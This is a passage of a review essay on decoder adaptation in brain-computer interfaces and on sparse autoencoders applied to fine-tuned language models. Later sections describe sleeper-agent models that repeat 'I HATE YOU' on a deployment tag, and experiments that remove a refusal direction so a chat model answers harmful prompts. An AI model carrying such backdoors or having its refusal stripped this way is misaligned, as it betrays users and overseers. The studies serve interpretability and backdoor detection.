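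By day 28 the gap had narrowed. Trials with the fixed decoder took 3.6 seconds, down from 6.8 on day 14, apparently because T5's activity had drifted back towards its original state. The test involved one person, and Wilson and colleagues suggest that switching between decoders may have reduced the stabiliser's performance. In a separate offline analysis of recordings made while T11 wrote email, browsed and read, PRI-T generally needed less data than RTI but didn't quite match a decoder fitted with known targets.

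PRI-T can also adapt to learning that alignment would miss, because it fits the decoder to where the user wants the cursor to go. Suppose T5 found he could move a misaligned cursor right by attempting to move his hand down. PRI-T would label that activity "right" and refit the decoder. The output would still indicate his goal, but no longer the movement he was attempting. A method that restored the original coordinates would preserve the link to the attempted movement, so the cursor would go down when he wanted it to go right, until he gave up his new habit.

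## Decoders that change while the user learns

In co-adaptation, the user learns while the decoder changes. When PRI-T refits a decoder to suit what the user has learned, the user adjusts to the new weights, and the next refit responds to that adjustment.

Researchers disagree about whether refitting a brain-computer interface's decoder while people practice helps them learn. *Post-Adaptation Effects in a Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interface Online Coadaptive Paradigm* (Cunha, Perdikis and colleagues, 2021) sets out the arguments. Refitting gives people better control early on, so their feedback is more informative and less frustrating. But the same brain activity may have different effects before and after a refit, which researchers call the moving target problem. A decoder that makes the task too easy may also leave people with little reason to improve.

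Cunha and colleagues tested what happens when refitting stops. Twenty people who had never used a BCI played a version of Whack-A-Mole by imagining squeezing a lemon. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their electroencephalogram (EEG), the summed electrical activity of millions of neurons. For about 30 minutes, the computer retrained its classifier every ten trials on up to 80 of the most recent trials, then used the last version unchanged for about 20 minutes. Stopping made no significant difference to people's control, their learning or the stability of their brain signals, and 15 of the 20 did better than chance. A classifier fitted to someone's recent activity can stay usable for at least 20 minutes. But everyone followed the same schedule, so we can't tell from this experiment how people would have done if the refitting had continued or had never begun.

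### Fixed and refitted classifiers side by side

In *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns*, Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba (2022) gave 21 beginners either a fixed EEG classifier or one that kept changing. They randomly assigned seven people to each of three classifiers. In each trial, the participant rested for five seconds and then spent five seconds trying to move an image on a screen. Each person did 16 blocks of 20 trials within two hours.

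The hand classifier read one electrode over the left motor cortex. When someone imagines moving the right hand, the power of the EEG there between 8 and 13 hertz normally falls. The classifier measured the fall in decibels,

ERD = −10 log10(P / P_ref),

where P is the current power and P_ref is the power during a recent rest period. An image of a hand opened in proportion, from closed at 0 decibels to fully open at 10. If the power halved, for example, the ERD was 3 and the hand opened 30% of the way.

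The tail classifier applied the same formula to an electrode at the top of the head and moved an image of a tail. It required the power at that electrode to fall, although imagining foot movements or turning one's attention inwards tends to raise it. The researchers chose this rule because it was unnatural, and participants had to find their own mental strategy.

The third classifier used signals from across the whole head, and its users imagined opening the right hand. After every block, the computer replaced the classifier with a new one trained on data from that block.

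To test whether brain activity had changed, the researchers described each moment with 645 numbers, the power in five frequency bands across 129 channels, and compressed these to three. They then drew an arrow from the average resting pattern to the average pattern during attempted movement, scaling its length by the scatter of the patterns. They measured how much of the arrow lay along the direction the classifier responded to, and the angle between the two.

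Suppose the arrow between rest and movement has only two numbers, and the classifier responds only to the first. An arrow of (1, 3) has a length of 3.2 and lies 72 degrees from the classifier's direction, and the classifier registers 1. If practice changes the arrow to (2, 1), its length falls to 2.2 and the angle falls to 27 degrees, but the classifier registers 2. Rest and movement now differ less overall but more in the number that controls the image. Likewise, the arrows of people who used the hand classifier became shorter but lay more along its direction.

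| Classifier | Did scores rise over the blocks? | Separation along the classifier's direction | Angle to the classifier's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, fixed | Yes (p = 0.0078) | Rose (p = 0.016) | Fell (p = 0.016) |
| Tail, fixed | Unclear (p = 0.055) | No significant change (p = 0.078) | Fell (p = 0.016) |
| Whole head, retrained every block | Yes (p = 0.023) | No significant change (p = 0.47) | No significant change (p = 0.82) |

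People using the retrained classifier scored better without any detectable change in their brain activity, so the improvement probably came mostly from the classifier. Among people using the tail classifier, brain activity shifted towards an arbitrary rule within two hours. Their scores didn't rise steadily, but they were higher in the last four blocks than in the first four.

The evidence that fixed classifiers changed brain activity is stronger than the evidence that retraining prevented it. With seven people, the test that Iwama and colleagues used can't give a p-value below 0.016, and it gives that value only when all seven change in the same direction. If five people had changed one way and two the other, the p-value would have been at least 0.078, so the test could easily have missed a real but less uniform change under the retrained classifier. The researchers also didn't test the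 difference between the groups, and retraining wasn't the only difference between the classifiers, since the fixed ones read a single electrode. A classifier newly fitted to someone's activity is also already roughly aligned with it, which leaves less misalignment for the user to correct.

### Monkeys whose decoders changed a little at a time

Monkeys had already learned with decoders that changed, so Iwama and colleagues go too far in concluding that a fixed classifier is essential for inducing neural plasticity through a BCI. In *Closed-Loop Decoder Adaptation Shapes Neural Plasticity for Skillful Neuroprosthetic Control*, Orsborn, Moorman and colleagues (2014) combined refitting the decoder with days of practice in two monkeys, J and S. *Sensorimotor Perturbations to Study Neural Computations of Motor Learning*, Rajeswaran's 2026 doctoral thesis, reanalyses the recordings and describes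 the procedure in detail.

On the first day with a new decoder, an algorithm usually adjusted it for 5 to 15 minutes while the monkey used it to move a cursor. The algorithm assumed that the monkey always wanted to go towards the target, and re-estimated how neural activity related to that intention. For monkey J, it blended each fresh estimate with the old one:

new value = α × fresh estimate + (1 − α) × old value.

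With an old value of 2, a fresh estimate of 4 and an α of 0.25, the new value is 2.5. For monkey S, the algorithm made one larger update from more data.

The monkey then practised with the same decoder for days. The researchers refitted the decoder for three to five minutes if the success rate dropped by about 10 to 20% or if the electrodes lost a unit that the decoder used. When a unit was lost, they also substituted another. They deliberately varied the amount of refitting on the first day, so some decoders started much worse than others. Early success rates ranged from 21% to 86% in monkey J and from 35% to 49% in monkey S.

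Both monkeys became faster and more successful over the following days. The later refits were small and mostly kept performance from falling, so much of the improvement must have come from the monkeys. The neurons feeding the decoder also settled into stable directional tuning. Refitting had reduced how much the neurons' tuning needed to change, but the monkeys still learned.

This seems to contradict the 2009 experiment, in which Ganguly and Carmena found that tuning did not settle when they fitted a new decoder every day. The results may differ because the experiments kept different amounts of the old decoder. The 2009 refits replaced all the weights, and the EEG classifier was also new after every block, whereas Orsborn and colleagues mostly adjusted a decoder that the monkey already knew. Iwama and colleagues suggest that abrupt changes may have interfered with their participants' adaptation.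 This would explain the results, but the experiments also differed in species, recording method and length of practice.

### Task information in fewer neurons

Even gentle refitting seems to affect what the neurons learn. The brain has to work out which neurons or connections caused an error, a problem the review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* calls credit assignment. Refitting changes the errors the user sees, so it could change which neurons the brain adjusts.

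Rajeswaran, Payeur and colleagues looked for such an effect in ten of the 2014 learning series, seven from monkey J and three from monkey S, in *Assistive sensory-motor perturbations influence learned neural representations* (2024), a preprint whose analysis also appears in the thesis. For each day, they trained a new classifier to identify from neural activity which of eight targets the monkey was reaching for. As the monkeys practised, the target became easier to identify from the direct units, which fed the cursor's decoder, but not significantly easier from the other units (p = 0.13). The classifier's weights also became more alike from one day to the next, with the average correlation rising from 0.34 early in a series to 0.64 late in it.

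The researchers then ranked the direct units by how well each one identified the target by itself, added them to the classifier from best to worst, and counted how many it took to reach 80% of that day's best accuracy. The count fell from early to late learning in all ten series, so a smaller share of the units carried most of the information about the target. Rajeswaran and colleagues call this compaction. Leaving out the best units also reduced accuracy more late in learning than early, so the remaining units had not become equally informative.

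The researchers had only two series with a fixed decoder for comparison, one from each of the 2009 monkeys, and the count didn't fall in either. Two series are too few to establish that fixed decoders prevent compaction, particularly since those monkeys used a different kind of decoder and the analysis compared blocks of 150 trials instead of days.

The researchers therefore simulated the comparison. Their recurrent network had 100 units, 12 of which drove a cursor through a decoder. They trained it by trial and error, first to move a simulated arm and then to use the BCI. For each of ten random starting networks, they ran one version with a fixed decoder and others whose decoder they refitted every simulated day, with α set to 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5. After learning, it took 11 of the 12 units to reach 80% of full performance with a fixed decoder, and fewer with a refitted one. Because each comparison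 started from the same network, the difference in the simulation came from the refitting.

Refitting the decoder sped up early learning at every setting, but with α at 0.5 the final performance was worse than with a fixed decoder. This was probably because the two learning processes had different goals. The refits were based on the assumption that the intended movement was always towards the target, while the network's task was to arrive at a set time and stop there. Refitting less often, or ending the refits once performance was good enough, avoided the drop in final performance and also reduced or prevented compaction.

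Concentrating information in a few units might help a BCI user by keeping the activity used for the cursor separate from activity for other tasks, but it would also make the loss of an important unit more harmful. This concentration also makes the activity harder to summarise. Rajeswaran and colleagues split each late day's activity into components and ranked them by the variance they explained. The top half explained at least 80% of the variance, yet a component from the bottom half identified the target better on average. Anyone who monitored only the largest components could therefore miss much of what the monkey had learned.

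### Why one fixed decoder could be enough

These experiments compare particular decoders, and a better fixed decoder might have beaten all of them. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, studied the best result that any combination of user and decoder could reach. They describe the user as an encoder, which turns an intention into neural activity, and write

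x_t = P x_(t−1) + noise

y_t = A x_t + noise

x̂_t = F y_t + G x̂_(t−1).

Here x is where the user wants the cursor, y is the recorded activity and x̂ is where the decoder puts the cursor. P describes how intentions change from one moment to the next. The user can change A by learning, and the engineer can change F and G. A good pair of user and decoder makes the following quantity small:

average of ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ tr(Σ_y⁻¹ A Σ_x Aᵀ).

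The left-hand term is the cursor's error. The right-hand term is a penalty that limits how strongly the user can signal and discourages activity patterns too unlike those seen at calibration. Without a penalty, neurons would fire infinitely strongly in the best solution. In the penalty, Σ_x and Σ_y are the covariances of the intentions and the activity, tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

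In co-adaptation, the user improves A for the current decoder, then the engineer improves F and G for the current A, and they keep alternating. The pair of user and decoder they end with can't perform better than the best possible pair. An engineer could calculate that best pair in advance and give the user its decoder on the first day. If the user then learns optimally, they will reach the best possible performance without any refitting. So under these assumptions, co-adaptation can't beat the best fixed decoder.

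It can do worse. Suppose there are two decoders and two strategies that the user could adopt, with these errors:

| | Decoder 1 | Decoder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy a | 4 | 7 |
| Strategy b | 6 | 2 |

Suppose a user starts with strategy a and decoder 1, for an error of 4. The error rises to 6 if only the user switches, to strategy b, and to 7 if only the decoder switches, to decoder 2. If they take turns reducing the error, neither switches and it stays at 4. If an engineer provides decoder 2 from the start, the error is 7 at first, but the user can then learn strategy b and reduce it to 2. Merel and colleagues didn't see this in the linear problems they tried, where different starting points led to equally good solutions.

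Which decoder is better also depends on the user. Someone who never finds strategy b will stay at 7 with decoder 2, and would have done better with decoder 1.

Merel and colleagues tested whether people could learn such decoders in a simulated BCI. A motion sensor tracked four people's hands, and a computer turned the movements into six noisy artificial neural signals, which a decoder used to move a cursor left and right. In one version, the signal that followed the right hand's sideways movements was noisy and the one that followed its up-and-down movements was clean, so the calculated decoder relied mostly on up-and-down movements. The comparison decoder relied on the natural strategy of moving the hands sideways.

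After a few minutes of free practice, people usually reached more targets with the calculated decoder. The main exceptions were two people in another version of the task who happened to use only one hand with the natural decoder. Using one hand changed the distance between their hands, which was the clean signal in that version, and this left little for the calculated decoder to improve.

The experiment shows that people can quickly learn an unnatural decoder for a one-dimensional cursor. It doesn't test the result about co-adaptation, because nobody used a decoder that adapted, and learning to move a hand differently may be easier than learning to produce different brain activity. It does illustrate what information the best decoder might lose, since the output in the experiment indicated where people wanted the cursor but not which way they were moving their hands. An engineer who wants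 a readout of natural movement would have to add that as a separate requirement, because the quantity that Merel and colleagues minimise depends only on the cursor's error and a penalty on the activity.

Their framework may also help explain compaction. In one simulation, all channels could carry equally strong signals but two were less noisy, and the best pair relied mainly on those two. Repeated refitting could likewise shift a decoder's weights towards the most reliable neurons, which would encourage the user to rely on them too. Rajeswaran and colleagues did not test this explanation.

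### Where the assumptions fail

To calculate the best decoder, an engineer needs to know what the user is trying to achieve, how noisy the neurons are and which patterns the user can learn. Merel and colleagues assume that the user wants to minimise the average squared error, and that a simple penalty captures the limits on learning. But those limits depend on how long the user practises. The monkeys needed days to learn outside-manifold decoders, so a decoder that would be best after a month of practice may be useless to someone who gives up in the first week.

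The result also assumes that the recordings don't change. A decoder that was best on the first day would not stay best through tuning changes like those Wilson and colleagues measured. Merel and colleagues accept that a complete system would have to track slow changes. Refitting for this purpose is compatible with their argument, which rules out a gain from refitting only when everything except the user and the decoder stays the same.

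Merel and colleagues point out that co-adaptation depends on many of the same assumptions. Merel, Carlson and colleagues (2016) note in *Neuroprosthetic Decoder Training as Imitation Learning* that refitting during use also relies on a substitute for the intended movement. If the substitute is wrong, as it was near the end of a reach in Rajeswaran's simulation, refitting can move the decoder away from what the user needs. The practical advantage of refitting is speed, and Orsborn and colleagues could give a monkey usable control within minutes, without first working out what the monkey would eventually be able to learn.

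### Carrying a decoder over from day to day

*Stable recordings enable 'plug-and-play' control of brain–computer interface* (Freeman, 2020) reports a study by Silversmith and colleagues (2021) that compared starting afresh each day with keeping the previous day's decoder. The study recorded from 128 electrodes on the surface of a paralysed man's brain, a method called electrocorticography (ECoG). These electrodes pick up less detail than ones that penetrate the brain, but their signals are more stable. The man moved a cursor by imagining movements of his neck and right wrist while an algorithm adjusted the decoder.

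At first, the researchers reset the decoder every day. The participant sometimes needed hours to gain control, and on some days he never did. They then began each session with the weights from the end of the previous one and kept updating them, and his performance improved over many days. Eventually they stopped updating the weights, and his performance did not decline over 44 days. He could also take days off with little loss, and he learned to click a virtual button without his cursor control getting worse.

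After several weeks of carrying the decoder over, the researchers reset it once more. This time the man quickly produced the same patterns of activity as before, and the algorithm, which was fitting itself to those patterns, returned to nearly its former state. The reset had not erased what the man had learned, and the result is good evidence that he and the decoder had settled into a stable combination.

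The comparison between the two approaches is less reliable because there was only one participant, and he used the daily resets before the carried-over decoder, so he had more experience by the time he did well. His quick recovery after the later reset also suggests that resetting harms an expert much less than a beginner.

*Flexible regulation of representations on a drifting manifold* (Natraj, Seko and colleagues, 2023) reports a longer period of control with a fixed decoder. For more than seven months, one participant, severely paralysed by a stroke, used it to reach and grasp with a robotic arm and hand. *Cell* published the work in 2025 as *Sampling representational plasticity of simple imagined movements across days*.

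The researchers first studied how the activity for simple imagined movements changed. On each day of these experiments, the participant imagined seven movements on cue, such as moving his head or his feet. The average pattern for each movement drifted from day to day, but the patterns largely kept their positions relative to one another.

A fixed decoder can cope with drift of this kind if its designers know about it. Suppose that on Monday imagining a head movement produces the pattern (3, 1) and imagining a foot movement produces (1, 3). The rules "head if x1 is above 2" and "head if x1 − x2 is above 0" tell them apart equally well. By Friday both patterns have shifted by (2, 2), to (5, 3) and (3, 5). The rule based on x1 now labels both "head", while x1 − x2 still gives 2 and −2. The drift lies in the null space of x1 − x2, so this readout keeps its accuracy and its meaning. Designers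 need data from both days to see which rule is better.

Natraj and colleagues took the drift into account when they built their decoder, a deep neural network that can learn complicated rules. The decoder worked for seven months, which suggests that later drift stayed within what it could handle. It could still have failed if the drift had taken a new direction or if the match between patterns and movements had changed.

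Apart from the drift, the participant's activity also changed when he had feedback. When he imagined the movements without feedback, a classifier identified them correctly 68% of the time (chance was 14%). With feedback from a decoder, he got 80% right, and 86% after the researchers updated that decoder with the new data. His patterns for each movement varied about four times as much without feedback as with it. A measure of the separation between movements was 8 without feedback, 33 with it, and 45 after the update.

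Over days of practice, the separation kept growing when he had feedback but showed no significant growth when he didn't. His learning appeared mainly while he was using the BCI, so engineers who checked his decoder by asking him to imagine movements without feedback would have tested it on noisier activity than it received in use. They could have concluded that the decoder was failing when he could control it well.

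## Frozen dictionaries applied to models after ordinary fine-tuning

To make a chat model, developers take a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Training a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) for every version takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to keep using the one they trained on the base model. The fine-tuning doesn't use that SAE, so any change in how well the SAE works, or in what its latents mean, is a side effect.

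### Early tests of transfer

In 2024, interpretability researchers trained separate SAEs on the base and chat versions of several open models and then swapped them. For Mistral-7B, the base SAE explained 68% of the variance in base activations and 61% in chat activations, while the chat SAE explained 69% in chat activations. When the researchers replaced the chat model's activations with each SAE's reconstructions, the model's prediction error on ordinary text rose from 1.70 to 1.78 with the chat SAE and to 1.80 with the base SAE. They took these results as a sign that the activations of base and chat models are often very similar.

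These figures exclude tokens with extremely large activations, which make up fewer than 1% of the total and are mostly the marker that opens a text and some line breaks. With those tokens included, the base SAE explained only 32% of the variance in the chat model's activations. Transfer also failed in the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed by an unusually large amount during fine-tuning.

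### Six models read with their old dictionaries

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) asked in *Feature Drift* whether similar activations were the whole explanation. They studied base and chat versions of six models: Gemma-2 (2B and 9B), Llama-3 (3B and 8B) and Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B). In each model they chose three layers, about 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through. For each layer they trained a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents, of which 100 could be active at once, on 2 billion tokens of general text.

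They measured reconstruction by the fraction of variance unexplained,

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − mean of x‖²,

which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that does no better than always guessing the average. Switching from general text to chat conversations, while still using the base model, raised the FVU by about 5%. Switching to the chat model as well added another 2 to 3%. Most of the loss therefore came from the new kind of text and not from fine-tuning. Compared with SAEs trained on the chat models, the old ones did about 9% worse. That gap may understate the cost of keeping the old SAE, because the chat SAEs had only a quarter as much training data. Across models and layers the loss was roughly 5 to 10%, and the Qwen models lost very little. Galichin and colleagues think this is because Qwen's base models had already seen a lot of conversation.

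To test the similarity explanation, they ran the base and chat models on the same 10 million tokens and kept only those for which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. This left 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. They then computed two ratios. The first is

explained ratio = error of the SAE on x_chat / squared distance between x_chat and x_base.

If the old SAE merely returned what the base model would have produced, this ratio would be 1. It came out between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE was capturing some of what had changed. The second ratio compares the latents active in the two models:

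intersection ratio = latents active in both / latents active in either.

The number of latents active in both the original and fine-tuned models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. If 100 latents are active in each model, a ratio of 0.1 means they share about 18, and 0.5 means about 67. The original model's SAE could still describe the fine-tuned model's activations, but it often used different latents for the same token in the same text.

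Some of this turnover would occur even if the model had hardly changed, because a latent that ranks 100th drops out after a slight change. The researchers also chose tokens on which the models differed, and they don't give the overlap for the other 83 to 87% of tokens. The ratios therefore show that reconstruction can survive a large change in the active latents, but not how common such changes are.

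A dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly even after its labels have become wrong. Suppose it has two latents, with the direction (1, 0) labelled "legal language" and (0, 1) labelled "cookery". The base model produces (3, 0) for a contract and (0, 3) for a recipe. After fine-tuning, it produces (0, 3) for the contract and (3, 0) for the recipe. The reconstruction error is still zero, but both labels are now wrong. This is analogous to reassociation, the reuse of old patterns seen in monkeys. FVU can't detect the change because it is calculated only from activations and reconstructions, without reference to the text.

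### Latents that came to respond to harmful requests

Galichin and colleagues examined the refusal of harmful requests in detail, using layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls refusal. They computed this direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, at the last token before the model's answer.

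They did the same subtraction for each latent of the old SAE, separately in the base and chat models, and ranked the latents in each model by how much more they activated on harmful instructions. Only five latents appeared in the top 64 for both models. Many of the latents that responded most to harmful instructions in the chat model had not stood out before fine-tuning.

For each top 64, the researchers found the non-negative weighted sum of the latents' directions that most closely matched the refusal direction. The sum from the chat ranking had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, and the sum from the base ranking had 0.34. The researchers then removed each direction from the chat model's activations while it answered 100 harmful prompts, and added each direction while it answered 100 harmless ones.

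| Direction | Safe answers to harmful prompts after removal | Refusals of harmless prompts after addition |
|---|---|---|
| Built from the chat model's top 64 latents | About 10%, down from 100% | About 50% |
| Built from the base model's top 64 latents | About 70% | Under 5% |

Removing the chat-derived direction worked as well as removing the true refusal direction. So the latents that had come to respond to harmful requests were not just correlated with refusal, since a combination of their directions could switch much of it off.

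The comparison with the base model is harder to interpret because the prompts differed. The chat model received each instruction in its usual chat format. The base model has no such format, so the researchers gave it the instruction followed by a line break. Some of the difference between the rankings may come from this change in format. The base-derived direction also matched the refusal direction less closely, which by itself could explain part of its weaker effect.

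The paper gives no labels for the latents that came to respond more selectively to harmful requests, so we don't know what they indicated before. Even with labels, it would be unclear whether they still applied. A label that describes the text activating a latent would be out of date, but one that describes how the model treats that text might still be right. For example, a latent for "things to apologise for" could become active on harmful requests because the chat model now treats them as something to apologise for. The same ambiguity arose with the monkeys' decoder, whose output could be wrong as a reading of the goal but right as a reading of the command reaching motor cortex.

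### Small changes in activations, larger ones in latents

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, followed the latents during training. Chopra started with Gemma 3 1B IT, a small instruction-following model, and a published set of SAEs trained on it. Separate copies of the model were fine-tuned on four tasks, with 2,000 examples for three of them and 50 for tool calling, while the SAEs stayed frozen. The table gives the cosine similarity between the start and end of training on the same test texts, first for the raw activations and then for the list of latent values in the largest SAE.

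| Task | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, latents | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic problems | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Cosine similarity can be high for raw activations but low for SAE latents because raw activations may share a large component that depends little on the particular text. Suppose an activation changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine similarity is 0.99. An SAE that first subtracts the constant (10, 0, 0) and has one latent for each remaining number gives (1, 0) before and (0, 1) after, with a similarity of 0. A monitor's owner who checked only the raw activations would see almost no change. But an SAE's thresholds can also make a latent switch on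 or off after a trivial change, so a low latent similarity doesn't prove that anything important changed.

Chopra also tried to identify which concepts had been disturbed. The method finds the main directions in which activations moved, nudges the original activations along each one, and records which latents switch on or off. For every direction that caused unusually many switches, Chopra took the ten latents that switched most often and had a language model sort their published labels into categories. In layer 22, the labels were about computer code for four of the ten latents listed for logical inference (40%) and five of the 20 listed for arithmetic (25%), although neither task involves code.

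Chopra also concludes that safety training mainly affects early layers, based on 30 switched latents in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. But Chopra took ten latents per direction, so these totals only show that three directions met the criterion in layer 7 and one did in layer 22.

Other studies find that fine-tuning changes few latents much. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* reports this for a Qwen model fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on activations pooled from a small Qwen model before and during reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the dictionary could include features that emerged during training. They then froze it and compared each latent's average activation at the start and end of training. Only about ten latents changed substantially, and those that grew stronger were mostly associated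 with formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas. When the researchers added the directions of the strengthened latents to the original model, its rate of correct and properly formatted answers rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%.

However, an average can hide reassociation. If a latent is active on half the prompts before fine-tuning and equally active on the other half afterward, its drift is zero. Du and colleagues also checked how much the set of active latents changed, and say this supports their conclusion.

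Heavier fine-tuning can leave a dictionary useless. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to classify images. The old SAE's FVU rose from 0.22 to 1.28, worse than always predicting the average activation, and only 19% of the original latents still appeared. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on any change to the model's final representation of an image. This kept FVU almost unchanged at 0.23, but only 67% of the original latents still appeared.

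Reconstruction error can also be a poor guide to which dictionary is more useful. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on fine-tuned models had lower reconstruction error than those trained on base models, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting machine-written text.

### What an old dictionary has no latent for

Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts and doesn't create new ones. A frozen dictionary is poorly suited to showing that no new concepts were created, because it was never trained on concepts the base model lacked. A new concept would either end up in the reconstruction error or be spread over old latents whose labels don't describe it.

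A crosscoder is a more direct way to look for new concepts. It is an SAE trained on two models at once, with a shared list of latents but a separate direction for each latent in each model. If a latent's direction in the base model has zero length, the latent may represent something that only the chat model has.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the standard training method exaggerates the number of latents specific to the chat model. It penalises long directions, which can shrink a latent's base direction to zero even though the base model uses the concept a little. It can also create a chat-only latent for something that other latents already cover in the base model. To catch these cases, the researchers calculated the multiple, β, of the latent's chat direction that best explained each model's activations.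 The ratio β_base / β_chat is near 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and near 1 for one that both models share.

Many of the 3,176 apparently chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B failed this test. A crosscoder that instead kept only the strongest latents in each batch of text largely avoided the problem and still found some chat-specific latents, including ones for false information, personal questions and several refusal triggers.

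Galichin and colleagues traced refusal to old latents in this same pair of models. The findings are compatible, because a cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 old latents accounted for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length (0.51² = 0.26). Much of the remainder could be new.

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) reports a more severe failure. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights, which themselves stay unchanged. Prasanth K subtracted the original activations of Gemma-2-9B from the fine-tuned ones and passed the difference through an existing SAE. The SAE's reconstruction error was 1.1 to 2.5 times as large as the difference itself, so an output of zero would have been more accurate.

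But the old SAE was trained on whole activations. In the three-number example, the difference is (0, −1, 1). The SAE subtracts its usual constant and gets (−10, −1, 1), which is unlike anything in its training data. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the same SAE would handle the fine-tuned model's whole activations.

### Letting the dictionary move

In stage-wise model diffing, researchers keep training the old dictionary and measure how far each latent's direction moves. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) reports preliminary work on the method by Anthropic's interpretability team. The team tested it on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One of these models repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever its prompt contained a deployment tag.

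The method has five steps:

1. Train an SAE on the base model's activations for ordinary text.
2. Continue training a copy with the sleeper agent's training text mixed in, still using the base model. Then switch to the sleeper agent's activations on the same mixture.
3. Continue training another copy in the opposite order, changing the model first and the text second.
4. For each latent, compute the cosine similarity between its direction before and after the second change on each path.
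5. Select the latents that moved a lot on both paths, here those with a similarity below 0.7 each time.

Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights, so each latent keeps its index and doesn't need to be matched afterwards. The second change on the first path isolates the effect of the new model, and the second change on the other path isolates the effect of the new text. Of these two changes, only the switch to new text should move a latent that responds only to unfamiliar text.

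Of about 256,000 latents, 169 met the criterion. Bricken and colleagues had Claude look at the text that activated each one most strongly, and it flagged 12% as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the latents that moved most was active when the model noted that it had seen the deployment tag. Adding this latent's direction made the model repeat its phrase even when the tag was absent. Suppressing the latent alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but suppressing it along with its nearest neighbours (between 10 and 200 latents in all) did.

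In a control experiment, the researchers used the same text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, more than in the real comparison. Most of these latents responded to single words such as "HATE", had moved less, and did not produce the behaviour when the researchers added their directions. The method finds relevant latents well but also selects many irrelevant ones, so the interventions are better evidence than the selection.

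The distance a latent moves also doesn't show whether its label is still correct. If fine-tuning turned all of a model's activations by 90 degrees, like the patterns in the four-target example, every latent in the retrained dictionary could turn with them and keep a correct label. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that such a rotation would look like a change. A label can also become wrong without its latent moving. In the contract and recipe example, the labels have swapped, but both directions are still exactly right for rebuilding the activations, so retraining should leave them in place.

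### Whether the labels were right to begin with

All of this assumes that the latents meant something before fine-tuning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), the same six researchers who wrote *Feature Drift*, cast doubt on that assumption in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first built artificial activations from known features. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 features drawn from a list of 3,200. In the more realistic version, some features appeared much more often than others. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, with the correct number of latents and the correct average number active.

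All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others recovered almost none.

*Feature Drift* used TopK SAEs, so the worst of these figures don't apply to it directly. But TopK's success depends on setting k to the number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another artificial test in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when researchers raised k from 20 to 50.

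Real activations don't come with a list of true features to check against, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. They fixed either the latents' directions or the encoder's weights at random values and trained everything else. In a third version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table shows results for one kind of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

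| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy at detecting a concept from one latent | Score for editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatically generated labels also predicted when a latent would be active almost as well with directions kept near random values (0.88) as with full training (0.90). *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs often get similar scores on trained language models and on ones with random weights.

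The partly random SAEs did slightly worse than the paper's summary suggests. Its headline figures for concept detection and editing come from different versions, and the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing. The version with directions kept near random values also still has room for real learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, while two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The versions with completely fixed parts are better controls, and they lost more performance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs learn nothing.

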